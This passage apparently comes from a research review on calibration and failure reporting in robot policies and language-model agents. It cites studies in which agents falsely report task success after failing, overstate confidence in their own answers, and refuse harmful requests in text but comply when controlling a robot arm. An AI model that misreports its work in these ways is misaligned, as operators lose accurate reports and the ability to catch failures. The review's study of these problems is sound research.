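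Those measures also treat a stop that leaves a glass safely on the table the same as one that makes the robot drop it. A better test would trigger stops at chosen moments, such as while the robot is grasping an object, carrying a full cup or handing something over, and record what happens to the object. The results would also help set the threshold, because the penalty for a stop, $S$, is low before the robot picks up the cup and much higher while the robot is holding it.

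## Comparison with miscalibration in language models

Language models can be well calibrated when the answer is a single token. On long tasks, where success depends on many actions in a row, they are often badly overconfident, as OpenVLA appears to be on LIBERO-10. General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots directly. They can report a failure in words, which most VLAs can't, but they often report success after failing.

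### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, which produces a base model that predicts the next token. They then use example conversations and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant, a stage called post-training.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then showed that post-training can undo this. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct, but afterwards the match was clearly worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's charts.

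Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy from 68% to 73% but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.22. The chat format explains little of the increase in ECE, because the post-trained models still had an average ECE of 0.19 without it.

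Post-training of this kind can't explain OpenVLA's miscalibration, because OpenVLA's robot training consists only of imitation, with the same type of loss as pretraining.

Little published evidence exists on the calibration of the strongest current models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks for each model but no calibration scores. Similarly, robot developers mostly publish success rates.

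### What language models say about their confidence

Chatbot users see words rather than token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state a percentage confidence in each of the four options, the average ECE was 0.61. Since three of the four options are always wrong, the models must have given many wrong answers high confidence. When the researchers instead asked whether an option was correct and read the probability of the token "true", the ECE was lower, at 0.29.

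The models' stated confidence was also 18 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

When language models aren't asked for their confidence, they give most wrong answers without any warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 25% of wrong answers expressed doubt, compared with 11% of right ones, and expressions of doubt were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing the two (AUROC 0.56). Some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or thing they referred to. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information.

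The closest parallel to a robot's rollout is a language-model agent working through a long task, such as fixing a bug in a program. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after such tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began, when the agent had less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards.

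Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a false-success rate of 76% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. In a telephone-support test where the simulated customer could independently check the result, false success made up 3% of failures. An independent check may matter more than the agent's own assessment, although the two tests used different tasks and models.

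### Why the same loss calibrates answers but not rollouts

OpenVLA and base language models both learn with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss described earlier. Kalai and colleagues explain why this loss tends to calibrate a base model. If scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. For example, if a model gives some options a probability of 0.90 but they are right only 70% of the time, lowering that probability to 0.70 reduces the loss.

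On a multiple-choice test, the token a language model is trained to predict is the correct answer, provided the training text is accurate, so the token's probability can also be the chance of being right. A robot policy is trained to predict a token that represents one small movement a demonstrator made, and whether the task succeeds depends on what happens afterwards. Even when the training loss is as low as it can be, the token's probability can be far below or far above the chance of success, as in the earlier examples of the bottle and the missed grasp.

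Small risks also accumulate over the many steps of a robot's task. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the robot would succeed only 37% of the time. A robot's mistakes can also take it outside its training data, whereas an exam question stays the same whatever a language model answers.

A long output alone doesn't prevent calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base language models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions, if one measures confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. But unlike a text answer, a robot's plan still has to work in the physical world after the model produces it.

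For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a long task has many valid paths, so whether one step is "correct" is poorly defined. It therefore sets a different target, in which the agent's confidence at every step should match the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. This target is the same as the value function that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use for robots. In both fields, learning it requires finished attempts with known outcomes.

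### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing after post-training partly because of how benchmarks score them. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

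They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $c$, the expected score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $c>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing no longer pays.

Robot benchmarks have the same flaw. LIBERO, for example, gives no credit for declining a task. OpenVLA can't have learned to guess from this scoring, because it has no way to decline and was not trained on benchmark scores. But the scoring gives developers little reason to add abstention. In simulated tests by Izzo and colleagues, their router raised successes from 637 to 708, which would be a modest gain on an ordinary leaderboard. If each failure subtracted one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, the score would rise from –166 to 658.

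### Vision-language models and what VLAs keep of them

A VLA starts out as a vision-language model, so it could inherit that model's uneven ability to detect uncertainty. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tested such models on ambiguous images and images that fit none of the expected categories. Newer and larger models did better but still often gave confident answers, because they tended to follow the instruction strictly. Telling them to abstain when unsure made them almost perfectly reliable in several tests with everyday photographs. It did not work for classifying galaxies, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise a hard case.

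Abstaining is harder when the answer depends on exploring a building. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes an agent that, when asked whether the bathroom floor is wet, answers "dry" without having visited the bathroom. The best frontier model in the study abstained on 43% of unanswerable questions, while humans abstained on 91%.

Vision-language models also struggle to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that they do well when the outcome is visible in how an object moves. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 detectors scored 0.77 overall.

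Nobody appears to have measured the same model's calibration before and after it became a VLA, so whether robot training damages calibration is an open question. Navasardyan and colleagues provide one indirect sign that it might, since models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the pretrained models they came from. The fine-tuned models learned to judge videos rather than to move an arm, but the result shows that narrow robot data can weaken a related skill.

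VLAs retain some useful information. For example, Izzo and colleagues' router relies on features from the VLA's vision-language backbone. The loss is clearer in the output, because OpenVLA can no longer write that an image is unclear.

### Which remedies carry over to robots

Resampling is a good way to detect when a language model is guessing at a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Asking again does not change the question, so the disagreement between the answers indicates that the model was guessing.

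A robot can resample its planned movement in the same way, but it usually can't repeat the physical attempt from the same starting state. If it breaks a glass on the first try, the glass is still broken on the second. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) builds such consequences into a simulated kitchen benchmark, where a cube dropped into a bin stays there and a wrong stamp on the final surface is permanent. Even if nothing can break, someone has to put the objects back before each new attempt.

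Testing in a simulator avoids the drawbacks of testing on a real robot, but Li and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check whether each simulated success carries over to the hardware. Resampling plans also misses errors that every sample shares, just as resampling a language model's answers can miss a popular misconception if the model repeats it each time.

A robot policy can state its confidence only if it can still produce text, and evidence from language models suggests that operators shouldn't take that confidence at face value. The wording of the request can help. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling agents to look for bugs in the finished work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. A robot's monitor could similarly ask a separate model for signs that a grasp has failed, without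 mentioning which system made the grasp. This might reduce the bias toward reporting success, but it would not help when the camera can't show whether two parts are touching.

Of the methods used on language models, probing internal states carries over best to robots. CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with captions, can label an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with high confidence. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small added network to predict whether CLIP's answer is right, and this network detects errors considerably better than CLIP's own probabilities do. SAFE applies the same idea to robots.

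The labels are much easier to get for images, because a dataset already contains the right answers, whereas each example of robot failure requires a robot to fail. Probing also requires access to the network's internal activity, which operators don't have when they rent a commercial model over the internet, as in most experiments with language models that control robots.

Before it starts moving, a robot can refuse a task as easily as a chatbot can, but refusing becomes harder once the robot is holding something. A model that refuses in text may also fail to refuse when it controls an arm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested six models with harmful requests. The models refused 72% of such requests in text, but refused in 18% of 612 trials on a physical robot. Declining a dangerous request is different from declining one that is too difficult, but the result is still a reason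 to test abstention on the robot itself.

### Language models that control robots

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can control a robot arm by specifying exact gripper positions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on RoboDojo, a difficult simulated benchmark, and ranked ahead of 40 trained robot policies. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 0.9%. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a success rate of 83.5% for Astra on LIBERO-Plus. Astra's main practical weakness is speed. It pauses for seconds before each movement (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

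*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) provides the best data on whether such models report their own failures. It tested six general-purpose models on LIBERO-10, with 1,800 rollouts in total. At each step, the model could move the arm, declare the task done, or give up and explain why. Astra performed best, with a 44% success rate at high reasoning effort.

In 681 of the 1,400 failed rollouts (49%), the model gave up. In another 287 (21%), it falsely reported that the task was done. The remaining 432 hit a limit on steps, calls or cost, or ended in a technical error, before the model did either.

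When a model gives up, the operator learns of the failure, so about half of these failures were not silent. Without an added monitor, OpenVLA would have reported none of them. But the report may come too late to prevent damage, as when one model knocked over the basket before giving up. The prompt required the models to check every grasp in both camera images and to declare success only on clear evidence, so they may report fewer failures without these instructions.

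The experiment can't show how far to trust a model that declares success. The simulator ended each rollout as soon as the task was complete, so no model could correctly declare success.

RoboQuest does measure this, because the robot has to press a button to submit its work. Only 27% of Astra's submissions were correct, compared with 44% for Gemini 4 Argon, 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some wrong submissions don't reflect misplaced confidence, because the models could see how many decisions they had left and Astra tended to submit unfinished work when few remained. Opus 5.5 more often stopped without submitting, and none of the rollouts that models ended this way had reached their goal.

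Many errors came from acting before gathering the necessary evidence. In one task, the robot had to use a balance to find the parcel with an unusual weight. Three of the models put 71% to 84% of the wrong parcels they selected into the box before any weighing could have shown whether those parcels were the odd one. π0.5, fine-tuned on 5,000 demonstrations from the benchmark, almost never succeeded and mostly ran out of time, so it made few false claims, but it also gave no explanation.

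A benchmark's design can also cause false declarations. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) ran Astra 50 times on each of 16 simulated tasks that require memory, and it succeeded in 92.1% of the 800 rollouts. In 25 of the 63 failures, it declared the task complete too early. Of these, 23 came from one task, in which the robot had to move a cube the way a video showed. When the video showed pushing, the simulator required the gripper to be open at the end, but Astra had left it closed or was still holding the stick. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of another system in which about a quarter of failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

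Published success rates can also hide how much a model relies on being told that it has finished. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a RoboDojo experiment that removed information about task completion from the responses the agents received. The agents then had to decide for themselves when to stop, and the average scores of two systems fell, one from 83.2 to 63.5 and the other from 42.0 to 26.1.

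No study appears to have compared these models with VLAs on the same failures using AUROC or calibration. These models report more failures than a VLA without a monitor, but it is unclear whether they do better than a VLA with a trained success predictor.

Language models can also improve the check itself. In *ATLAS* (2026), an agent reviews a robot's earlier attempts and revises the rule that decides whether the robot is holding an object. In 103 later attempts with a real robot, which grasped nothing in 72 of them, the revised rule produced two thirds fewer false reports of success. In another test, the agent rewrote the phrase that the robot used to locate an apple. The robot lifted the apple in 37 of 60 attempts with the agent's help and in none of 60 without it. Each review took about a minute, during which the robot kept acting on the old phrase.
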